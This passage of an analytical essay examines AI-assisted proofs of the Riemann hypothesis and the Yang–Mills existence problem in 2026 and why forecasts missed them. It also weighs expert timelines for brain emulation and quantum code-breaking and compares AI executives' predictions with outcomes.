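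OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including one on the Yang–Mills problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions fit experiments extremely well. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must prove both that the theory exists, meaning that it rests on a consistent mathematical footing, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists.

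Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that a committee of five outside physicists, convened by OpenAI, declared itself satisfied on 10 November after checking that the theorem in about a million lines of Lean code corresponds to the problem. The committee published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members said they did not claim to understand fully. The Yang–Mills problem as a whole is still unsolved, because the new proof establishes nothing about the mass gap.

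### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. If so, the frequency of primes always stays close to its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the conjecture that he had found with an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper.

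The volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, announced the next day that they had "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their statement, which describes four checks:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
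- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The check on the wording matters most, because a false or trivial theorem with a famous name can easily be mistaken for the real one. Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to suit his argument, because Mathlib's developers had written it long before. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes that work. Two of the proof checkers also have formal proofs that they can't accept a false result, provided standard set theory is sound.

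Other mathematicians repeated the tests. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no added assumptions. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider families that number theorists study. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The proof came from a company's employee, but anyone with enough computing power can test it, so it deserves much more weight than the company's word.

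Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but don't yet know how it works. Alpöge says he hasn't mastered the parts that Claude supplied. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed the code to about 76,000 lines. If that is right, people may be able to follow the argument fairly soon.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded a prize for either problem. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't pay before late 2028. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, dated 4 December 2026, called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said that the work of understanding the proof lay ahead. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*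 quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying of the prize, "We haven't decided". The Lean check is the better standard for scoring forecasts, since the question was when someone would solve the problem, not when the institute would award the prize. By that standard, the event that superforecasters had given a 10% chance happened almost six weeks before the deadline.

### Why the forecasts missed

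A forecaster could have started from the record of the Millennium problems. From 2000 to the summer of 2026, six problems stayed open for all 26 years and one for about three. That is one solution in roughly 160 problem-years, or about a 0.6% chance per problem per year. This rate depends on how many capable people worked on the problems as well as on how hard they are. Few mathematicians can make a serious attempt on a Millennium problem, and most of those who can work on something else.

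OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a mathematical physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme was very complicated but had no obvious fatal obstacle, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". The problem stayed open for decades longer because hardly anyone was willing and able to do the work.

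If each serious attempt has the same small, independent chance of success, the effect of adding more attempts is easy to calculate:

| Attempts compared with before | One given problem solved within a year | At least one of six solved within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| 10 times as many | 5.8% | 30% |
| 100 times as many | 45% | 97% |

The table exaggerates what copies of an AI system can do, because a thousand agents with the same training may all make the same mistake. But it shows how a forecaster who judged the problems' difficulty correctly could still be wrong by decades if they assumed that the number of solvers would stay about the same.

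Many forecasters also thought that more attempts wouldn't help without new ideas. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. He may well have been right. According to Alpöge, the proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. That argument depends on a kind of multiplicity (counting a root more than once) that has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Alpöge says that he chose the general approach, which combined two quite different ideas from a simplified problem, and that Claude found a way to imitate the multiplicity with a long chain of transformations from another part of number theory.

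If other mathematicians confirm this account, the obstacle Tao described was real, and he misjudged only how long it would take to overcome. For now the evidence is mostly one participant's note. The other results seem to have needed less originality. On the day of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that Alpöge and Buckmaster, in their own work on related fluid equations, had pushed a promising approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa further than its inventors had. Buckmaster said OpenAI had used a similar approach.

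The rest of the error came from treating the problems as separate. Until 2026 this was reasonable, since a proof of the Poincaré conjecture was little evidence of when someone would solve Navier–Stokes. But a general tool raises the chance of solving many problems at once, so the first success is evidence about all the others. Suppose a forecaster had thought in early 2026 that there was a 20% chance of a tool that would multiply serious attempts by 100. Suppose also that the chance of solving Navier–Stokes within the year was 45% with the tool and 0.6% without it. The likelihood ratio is about 75, so news of a solution should have raised the forecaster's probability that the tool existed from 20% to about 95%. The chance that one of the other five problems would be solved in the next three months would then have been about one half.

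With a tool that multiplied attempts by only ten, the same calculation gives about 5%, so the superforecasters' 10% was defensible if they expected a modest acceleration. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October was evidence of the larger acceleration. It also contributed directly to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge's timeline of the proof, as Mowshowitz describes it, begins with one of the results OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later.

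Another explanation is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than everyone had thought. The number theorist Alessandro Masullo had been writing his own proof without AI, and a colleague announced it within hours of Alpöge's. It is about 940 pages long, and Masullo says it is far from ready. If he can repair it, unaided mathematicians were also much closer than the forecasts implied. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who works on AI safety. Soares accepts that the problem may have been easier than expected, but says the same could then be true of finding much more efficient AI algorithms. In either case, forecasters had inferred too much from 167 years of failed attempts.

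### How far the lesson reaches

Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well. An AI system can produce thousands of faulty arguments at little cost beyond computing, and Lean will reject them without anyone reading them. Large companies can afford even the expensive attempts. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, puts AI companies' spending on such problems at tens of millions of dollars. A hundredfold increase in proposals might make little difference in a field where every trial takes years or nobody agrees on what counts as success. Much of engineering and medicine is like that, so the mathematical results don't necessarily carry over to physical technologies.

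*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that producing proofs may no longer be the main bottleneck for mathematicians. People still need time to explain them, as with the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs. We can't yet say that 2035 was too late a forecast for when mathematicians would *understand* why the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann problem since his student days and steered Claude towards the approach that worked. The proof therefore clearly meets LEAP's standard of substantial assistance, but it is a weaker example of AI solving a problem alone. He hasn't released his prompts or said how much computing he used, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to him and how much to Claude. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked on Navier–Stokes with much less guidance, although the company admits that it took up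 the problem after hearing that other mathematicians were making progress on similar questions.

Some traders overcorrected after the Riemann proof. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that the market price for a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. The Riemann proof would justify that rise only if it was at least 19 times as likely given a resolution before 2028 as given none. That is hard to believe, since traders already knew about Navier–Stokes and the October results. Mowshowitz calls the rise an overreaction but thinks the old price was too low.

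Witten still guesses, "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish", that a proof of the mass gap, the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, is "pretty far off". Balaban had left a programme that the AI could complete for the half OpenAI claims to have solved, but Witten sees nothing comparable for the mass gap. His guess is another hard-problem estimate, though a better one than most because he gives a specific reason for it. But Tao gave an equally specific reason for expecting the Riemann hypothesis to be hard, and the proof came eight months later. If nobody has a workable approach to the mass gap, more attempts will help only if AI can find one. The Riemann proof is the best evidence so far that it can, at least with an expert steering it.

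## Does one missed breakthrough discredit the consensus on other hard problems?

It is tempting to draw a much broader lesson from language models and the proofs of 2026. If AI researchers and mathematicians were wrong by decades about their own subjects, why believe the neuroscientists who put a digital copy of a human brain about a century away, or the physicists who give less than even odds of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years? The argument runs:

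1. Experts failed to foresee what large language models would be able to do.
2. Expert timelines are therefore unreliable.
3. Another technology that experts call distant may therefore be near.

Experts largely failed to foresee what language models would do. But a few related misses in one field are weak evidence about forecasters in other fields. Even if every expert timeline were unreliable, the predicted dates could be too early as easily as too late.

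The conclusion also depends on what "may" means. If it means only that early arrival is possible, the experts already agree, because they give it some probability. The argument is interesting only if it gives them a reason to raise that probability, and then we need to know by how much.

### What unreliability does to a forecast

Suppose a panel gives a technology a median wait of 40 years, with an 80% chance that the wait will be between 16 and 98 years. A forecaster then loses confidence in the panel but has no idea whether it tends to be early or late. The natural response is to keep the median and widen the range around it. If the forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale (a wait can't be negative) and the forecaster doubles its width, the result is:

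| | Panel's forecast | After widening |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 40 years | 40 years |
| 80% range | 16 to 98 years | 7 to 240 years |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 2% | 16% |
| Chance of a wait over 100 years | 10% | 26% |

Someone who worries mainly about early arrival therefore has good reason to care how reliable the panel is, even without knowing whether its forecasts tend to be too early or too late. But losing confidence in the panel also makes a wait of more than a century much more likely, which people who use the argument seldom mention.

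A forecaster needs evidence that the panel tends to predict breakthroughs too late before moving its median date earlier. The record doesn't show that experts in general have this bias. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated progress in AI also overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture.

### How far trust should fall

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster is 80% confident that a panel of AI experts is calibrated and gives a 20% chance that it is biased towards predicting advances too late. AI then passes a milestone that had a 10% probability if the panel was calibrated and 40% if it was biased. Because the milestone was four times as likely under bias, the odds that the panel is calibrated fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the forecaster's confidence in it falls from 80% to 50%.

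The forecaster also started with 80% trust in a panel in another field. If the AI panel has a fault, there is a 30% chance that this second panel shares it. Otherwise, the news from AI has no bearing on the second panel. The forecaster's trust in the second panel therefore falls to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 80%, or 71%.

Suppose the second panel's technology has a 4% chance of arriving by 2036 if the panel is calibrated and a 15% chance if it is biased:

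| | Trust in the second panel | Chance of arrival by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI surprise | 80% | 6.2% |
| After it, with a 30% chance of a shared fault | 71% | 7.2% |
| After it, with a fault that is certainly shared | 50% | 9.5% |

A surprise that cuts trust in the AI panel from 80% to 50% moves the other forecast by one percentage point. More surprises of the same kind would not move it much further. Even if the forecaster became certain that the AI panel was biased, trust in the second panel would still be 56%, and the chance of arrival by 2036 would be 8.8%.

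To get a larger effect, the forecaster would have to raise the 30% or the 15%, and further misses about AI aren't evidence for raising either. The 15% depends on how close the other technology would be if its experts were too cautious, and the 30% depends on whether the two panels would be wrong for the same reason. They might share the habit Yudkowsky described of saying "decades away" whenever the route isn't visible. But Fye and colleagues found late errors about as common as early ones, so that habit can't be strong in every field.

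### When the argument for a forecast is wrong

There is a more careful version of the thought that experts might be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss scientific assurances that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, with the risks of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. They point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. With *X* for the event and *A* for "the argument is sound", the probability we want is

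P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Ord and colleagues give the example of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

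The correction is far smaller for an ordinary timeline. If the second panel's reasoning has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the chance of arrival by 2036 is 15% in that case, its 4% estimate rises to 5.1%. If the panel had instead given one chance in 10,000, the same doubts would have raised the figure to about 1.5%, or 150 times as much. So the possibility of a mistake is a much stronger objection to experts who say "almost certainly not" than to those who already allow a modest chance.

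Ord and colleagues grant that added uncertainty could just as well lower a probability. They say it raises the probability in their cases only because the starting estimates are so low that almost any alternative is higher. An estimate close to 100% would fall for the same reason.

The formula also includes the chance of the event if the argument fails, which people tend to skip. Suppose a panel expects a long wait because of some obstacle, and the obstacle turns out not to exist. The forecaster is left with whatever estimate they would have made without the obstacle, such as a base rate for ambitious research projects. These base rates are usually low, so the obstacle's absence doesn't make the technology imminent.

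### AI as a common cause

The best case for applying the lesson to other fields rests mainly on AI's usefulness across research, rather than on experts' habits. Nearly all research involves reading, calculating, writing code and thinking of things to try, and AI now does some of that work very well. The mathematical results of 2026 showed how one general tool can help solve several seemingly unrelated problems sooner. If the same tool speeds up neuroscience, physics and chemistry, any panel that assumed research would continue at its usual pace has set its timeline too long. These errors would have a known direction and a shared cause, which the simpler argument lacked.

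This version of the argument would work even if experts had predicted language models perfectly. It depends on what AI can do for other fields and on whether expert panels in those fields have already allowed for it. A panel that set its timeline expecting AI to double the pace of research shouldn't shorten that timeline when the doubling happens.

Membrey (2026) states the optimistic view strongly in *AI and encryption*, saying that progress that might once have taken 50 years could now take five. He offers no calculation for this figure, and he is chief research officer of ExpressVPN, which sells a service with the newer encryption he recommends.

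Whether a tenfold gain of that sort is possible depends on how much of the work consists of thinking. Trials, factories, permits and specialised materials take time that better reasoning can't simply remove. Suppose a project would take 30 years at the ordinary pace, and its tasks have to follow one after another:

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Total time if that share goes ten times faster | Total time if that share takes no time at all |
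|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24.6 years | 24 years |
| 50% | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 3 years |

A project that is half experiment and construction will take at least 15 years, however good the AI is. Pure mathematics, by contrast, belongs at or beyond the bottom row. After a technology works in a laboratory, people still have to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and social transformation as separate stages, and count the speed of adoption among the main points on which AI forecasters disagree.

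The table's weakness is that it treats the slow share as fixed. A good theory can reduce it by letting researchers skip nine experiments out of ten, or by showing that a much smaller machine will do. The slow share can also grow if AI produces more promising designs than laboratories have time to test. The balance between these effects will differ by technology. Brain emulation and quantum computing are useful to compare because thinking has so far helped one much more than the other.

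### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation would be a digital version of a brain that copied its inner workings so closely that its behaviour was indistinguishable from the original's. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists when one would exist for three species. They surveyed 312 people between August and October 2024, of whom 33 had published on the physical traces of memory and 279 came from the abstract lists of a conference on computational neuroscience. The median answers were:

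| Species | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of those did not finish. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people probably didn't take part because they were enthusiastic about emulation. The dates for humans are also imprecise, because after 2095 the questionnaire offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". A respondent who thought 2112 would have had to choose 2125.

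If we treat the figures for human emulation as one forecast, they imply a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year until 2075 and 1.2% a year for the 50 years after that. The chance of a human emulation by 2036 would then be about 2%, or less if the respondents expect the rate to climb steadily. The respondents are close to saying "almost certainly not" for the next decade, which is where Ord and colleagues' correction has the most effect.

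The forecast for human emulation concerns a hard problem because nobody knows what an emulation must copy. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between nerve cells and the strength of those connections. Most thought a scan would have to capture structures about 500 nanometres across, and most thought it could ignore the atomic make-up of individual molecules, but they had no clear shared view on anything in between. The required resolution matters in practice because a scan at 5 nanometres, roughly the size of a protein, records a million times as many points as a scan at 500.

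The respondents also disagreed about whether a preserved brain holds enough information. They were asked for the chance that someone could in theory decode at least some memories from a brain preserved by the best current method. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people gave an answer near the median. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found no reliable difference between specialists in memory, preservation or neural modelling and the other respondents.

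AI can help a great deal with parts of this work, such as tracing nerve cells through millions of microscope images, but it can't tell from the images alone which features carry a memory. To find out, researchers have to change one feature in a living animal and see whether the animal forgets, and AI can't speed up the animal's learning.

The worm shows that a map can be of little use without this knowledge. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 nerve cells in 1986, and 38 years later the median neuroscientist still thought an emulation was about two decades away. However, a computer model built from a map of a fruit fly's brain has partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour, although that is instinct rather than memory.

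None of the questionnaire's six parts was about AI, so we don't know how far the respondents allowed for it. Someone who thinks they ignored it can reasonably expect earlier dates, mostly for the stages that depend on analysing data. But the respondents also gave a worm emulation a 10% chance by 2035. If one appeared in 2028, that would be more direct evidence than any surprise from language models that these neuroscientists' forecasts for this technology are too late.

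### Code-breaking quantum computers

RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure because ordinary computers can't find the two prime factors of a very large number in any reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so error-prone that engineers have to combine many physical qubits into each reliable "logical" one. The usual measure of the threat is the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys.

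*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) put the number of qubits needed at 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut it to under one million, for a calculation lasting just under a week. Both papers assumed the same hardware, including an error rate of 0.1% and qubits laid out on a flat grid, so the whole reduction came from better methods.

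Much of the reduction in qubits came from getting past a supposed minimum. Researchers had widely assumed that a quantum computer needs at least 2,048 logical qubits to do arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers, because it has to store them. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher avoided this by working with the small remainders left after dividing by many small primes, and keeping only an approximation of the final result. Their method needed roughly half as many logical qubits as the supposed minimum, but about 2 trillion basic operations instead of 3 billion. Gidney reduced the number of operations more than a hundredfold and found ways to store idle qubits more densely.

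The experts' theory was sound, but their bound failed because they assumed that the obvious way to store a number was the only way. Better ideas can also reduce how much hardware has to be built, since a machine with a million qubits is a much smaller project than one with 20 million.

The improvement was nevertheless close to trend. Membrey gives the 2012 estimate as a billion qubits, so the figure fell by a factor of 50 by 2019. The same pace would have brought it to about 700,000 by 2025. Two estimates are weak evidence of a trend, but anyone who had extrapolated from them would have had little reason to be surprised by the improvement.

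Several teams published lower estimates in 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Google and academic colleagues, concerns elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys than RSA and protects most cryptocurrencies. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), Google's team withheld its circuits and published only a cryptographic proof of their properties, but an independent group released a comparable design in June. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gave the lowest figure yet for breaking RSA-2048 within a few days, using cat qubits, which suppress one type of error on their own.

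| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, flat grid | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025, same hardware | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| March 2026, Google | 256-bit elliptic curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| 2026, "Pinnacle" design | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| October 2026, cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

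The last two rows assume different hardware, so they don't continue the same series. According to the Google paper, Pinnacle links each qubit to ten others, while a flat grid needs only four links per qubit, and nobody has yet simulated Pinnacle's error correction thoroughly. The paper's authors think a simpler machine with half a million qubits is probably easier to build. Mitchell, in *New quantum study raises concerns for online banking security*, notes that existing cat-qubit chips are small and that cooling a large one would be a major challenge. By Membrey's account, the best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits, far fewer than even the lowest estimate requires.

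Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has surveyed experts on how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. In the latest round, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gives a chance of 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The previous round, reported in their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, gave 19% to 34% for ten years.

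Each expert picks a band, such as 30% to 70%, and the institute averages the bottoms and tops of the bands to get the two ends of each range, so the ranges don't measure disagreement. Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum-security consultancy, warns in a review with the same title as the survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), that a few people changing bands could shift the results enough to make headlines. The survey is somewhat less sensitive than that. If one of the 26 respondents moves up into the 30% to 70% band, the top of that person's band rises by 40 points, which raises the upper figure by 1.5 points. It would take about ten such moves to raise it from 34% to 49%. But the panel had shrunk from 32 people to 26, so some of the rise may be due to who left.

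The revisions haven't all gone in one direction, either. Ivezic reports that the panel gave higher chances for the mid-2030s in its 2019 to 2021 surveys than in those of 2022 and 2023. The panel would probably now consider some of its past estimates too optimistic and others not optimistic enough, which is hard to reconcile with a steady bias towards predicting slow progress.

The experts attributed the latest change in their forecasts to events in their own field. They cited Gidney's paper and Google's Willow chip, on which a logical qubit had survived more than twice as long as the best physical one. This news raised the panel's higher figure by 15 points, and the lower qubit estimates of 2026 came out too late for the respondents to consider. The AI surprise would have a smaller effect. If the ten-year chance is 40% when the panel is calibrated and 60% when it is too slow, cutting trust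 in the panel from 80% to 71%, as in the earlier example, raises the forecast from 44% to 46%.

Over longer periods, doubt about the experts should lower the estimated chance of a breakthrough instead of raising it. Nearly half the respondents were more than 99% sure that a code-breaking machine would exist within 20 years. If there is a 10% chance that their reasoning is flawed, and the machine has only a 40% chance of arriving in that case, the estimate should be about 93%. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) finds that forecasts based on hardware progress still differ from expert surveys by about a decade, and places the most likely period in the 2040s.

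AI could speed up the search for better algorithms, and researchers already use it for related work. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents do much of the work of putting quantum attacks on RSA and elliptic curves into machine-checkable form. The remaining problems are more physical. In the Global Risk Institute's survey, the physicist Bill Coish identified a different bottleneck in each of the rival quantum computer designs, including lost photons, poor links between chips and slow operation. He called these engineering limits and still expected someone to break RSA within 15 to 20 years.

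It may also be possible to break current cryptography without a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The agencies described this as a threat alongside quantum computing, which suggests that at least some of the discoveries work on ordinary computers. They also said there was no immediate and widespread danger, but published too little for outsiders to judge. A survey limited to quantum computers would not cover this possibility.

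Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new attack on the mathematics behind two replacement standards, which governments chose because they should resist quantum computers. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that this attack does need a quantum computer, and Membrey says it beats existing methods only on versions far larger than anyone uses. Several cryptographers cited in Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* consider it very far from practical. One of them, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

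The result is evidence that AI can speed up the theory of code-breaking. Defenders can't speed up their work to match, because they have to find every place where an organisation uses the old encryption, then replace software and often equipment. An executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline for American federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. CNA's *Explainer-Why the race is on to protect encryption* quotes Dustin Moody of the US standards agency NIST as saying that past changes of this kind took 10 to 15 years.

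## How accurate have people with a stake in the answer been?

Many of the earliest dates for powerful AI come from the heads of companies that build it. They gain money, status or influence if people believe them, so many listeners discount their forecasts. But company leaders have lately predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than most forecasters without such a stake. In self-driving cars and fusion power, though, people with just as much at stake named dates and missed them by years.

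### What AI company leaders predicted

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

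Todd started with his own March 2025 article and questions he had answered as a LEAP panel member, then added a survey of AI researchers and a few other forecasts. Much of this material concerns benchmarks and revenue, where AI did especially well. The panel must also answer the questions it is given, while a chief executive chooses what to predict and how vaguely, so the two records aren't directly comparable. Todd has a stake in the result too, because critics of his article, which took AGI by 2030 seriously, had accused him of believing chief executives' hype. However, he reports his own wrong forecasts, most of which were too cautious.

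Todd gives a high mark to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, because its own team estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. Both may be right, since Todd relies more on benchmarks and Naam on everyday work.

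The best-known missed forecast by an individual is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where it wrote essentially all code. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and whether its design is secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He didn't say whose code he meant, and the forecast's accuracy depends heavily on that.

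Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates the paper's US figure to the end of 2024, a few months before Amodei spoke. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' work, asks developers to estimate the share of AI-written code themselves. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* gives an outside estimate for Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reports a figure from a company spokesperson, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's own count.

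| Code counted | Date | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub | late 2024 | 29% | Daniotti and colleagues |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | about 50% | Redwood Research |
| Code across Anthropic | January 2026 | 70% to 90% | Fortune |
| Merged code at over 500 organisations | early 2026 | about 30% | DX |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | over 80% | Anthropic |

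Merged code is code that has gone into a shared code base. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90% if they include scripts and experimental code. Amodei was wrong by a wide margin about programming in general. For his own company, his forecast was several months too early by the broader count, and the published figures don't show that Anthropic had reached 90% of merged code even after 14 months.

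Redwood's reviewer objects more to what Amodei said afterwards than to the forecast itself. In an interview about seven months after the forecast, Amodei called it "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then said it held on many teams but not uniformly. The reviewer reads the forecast as giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of a miss. He thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability, which implies he thought a miss was at least 70% likely. A twofold difference in probability is modest evidence against Amodei's judgment.

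In an interview on 8 April 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes a slightly looser version from the same conversation, "probably next year, within two years". Both dates passed without a system that most observers would describe that way. AI has since outdone every mathematician on some problems, but Musk's definition, "smarter than the smartest human", was broader than mathematics.

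Sam Altman was more careful. In January 2025 he wrote that the year "may" bring the first AI agents to "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce, according to NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI and its rivals sold such systems in 2025, mainly to programmers. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Altman said AI had reached "major economic utility" over the previous few months. By his account, the change came around the end of 2025 or slightly later.

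These cases fit Todd's rule fairly well, except for Musk's. But the rule concerns promises about the next six months, and it's unclear how to apply it to longer forecasts. At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said with 70% to 80% confidence that in two to four years models would match Nobel prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. If leaders are up to a year late however far ahead they predict, the end of that window moves from 2029 to 2030. If everything takes up to three times as long as they say, it moves to 2037.

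### Being right about the machine and wrong about the job

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reaches a much harsher verdict than Todd. By September 2026 the website had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows and marked four as missed, including all three above. But its editors pick the "loudest" predictions, which favours extreme ones, and one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%. The single hit was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its forecaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky, hadn't said this would happen, only that the probability was "at least 16%", though he deserves credit for going higher than the person he was arguing with, who said 8%.

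The fourth miss came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then working part-time for Google. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The Ledger counts this as wrong because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

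That is a fair test of his advice about training, but his separate claim about scans has held up better. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, quotes a 2026 interview in which Hinton gives two reasons for his mistake. When AI makes scans cheaper to interpret, hospitals order more of them. He had also assumed the whole profession worked like one former student, who disliked people and had found a job that consisted only of reading scans. Hinton says regulators have now approved about a hundred AI systems to read scans.

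In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania argues that people in the industry have been right that AI would improve very quickly, but that the transformed economy many of them also predicted has yet to appear. They see the systems' abilities up close but have no special knowledge of hospitals. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks did not help him predict the demand for X-rays.

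### Robotaxis and reactors

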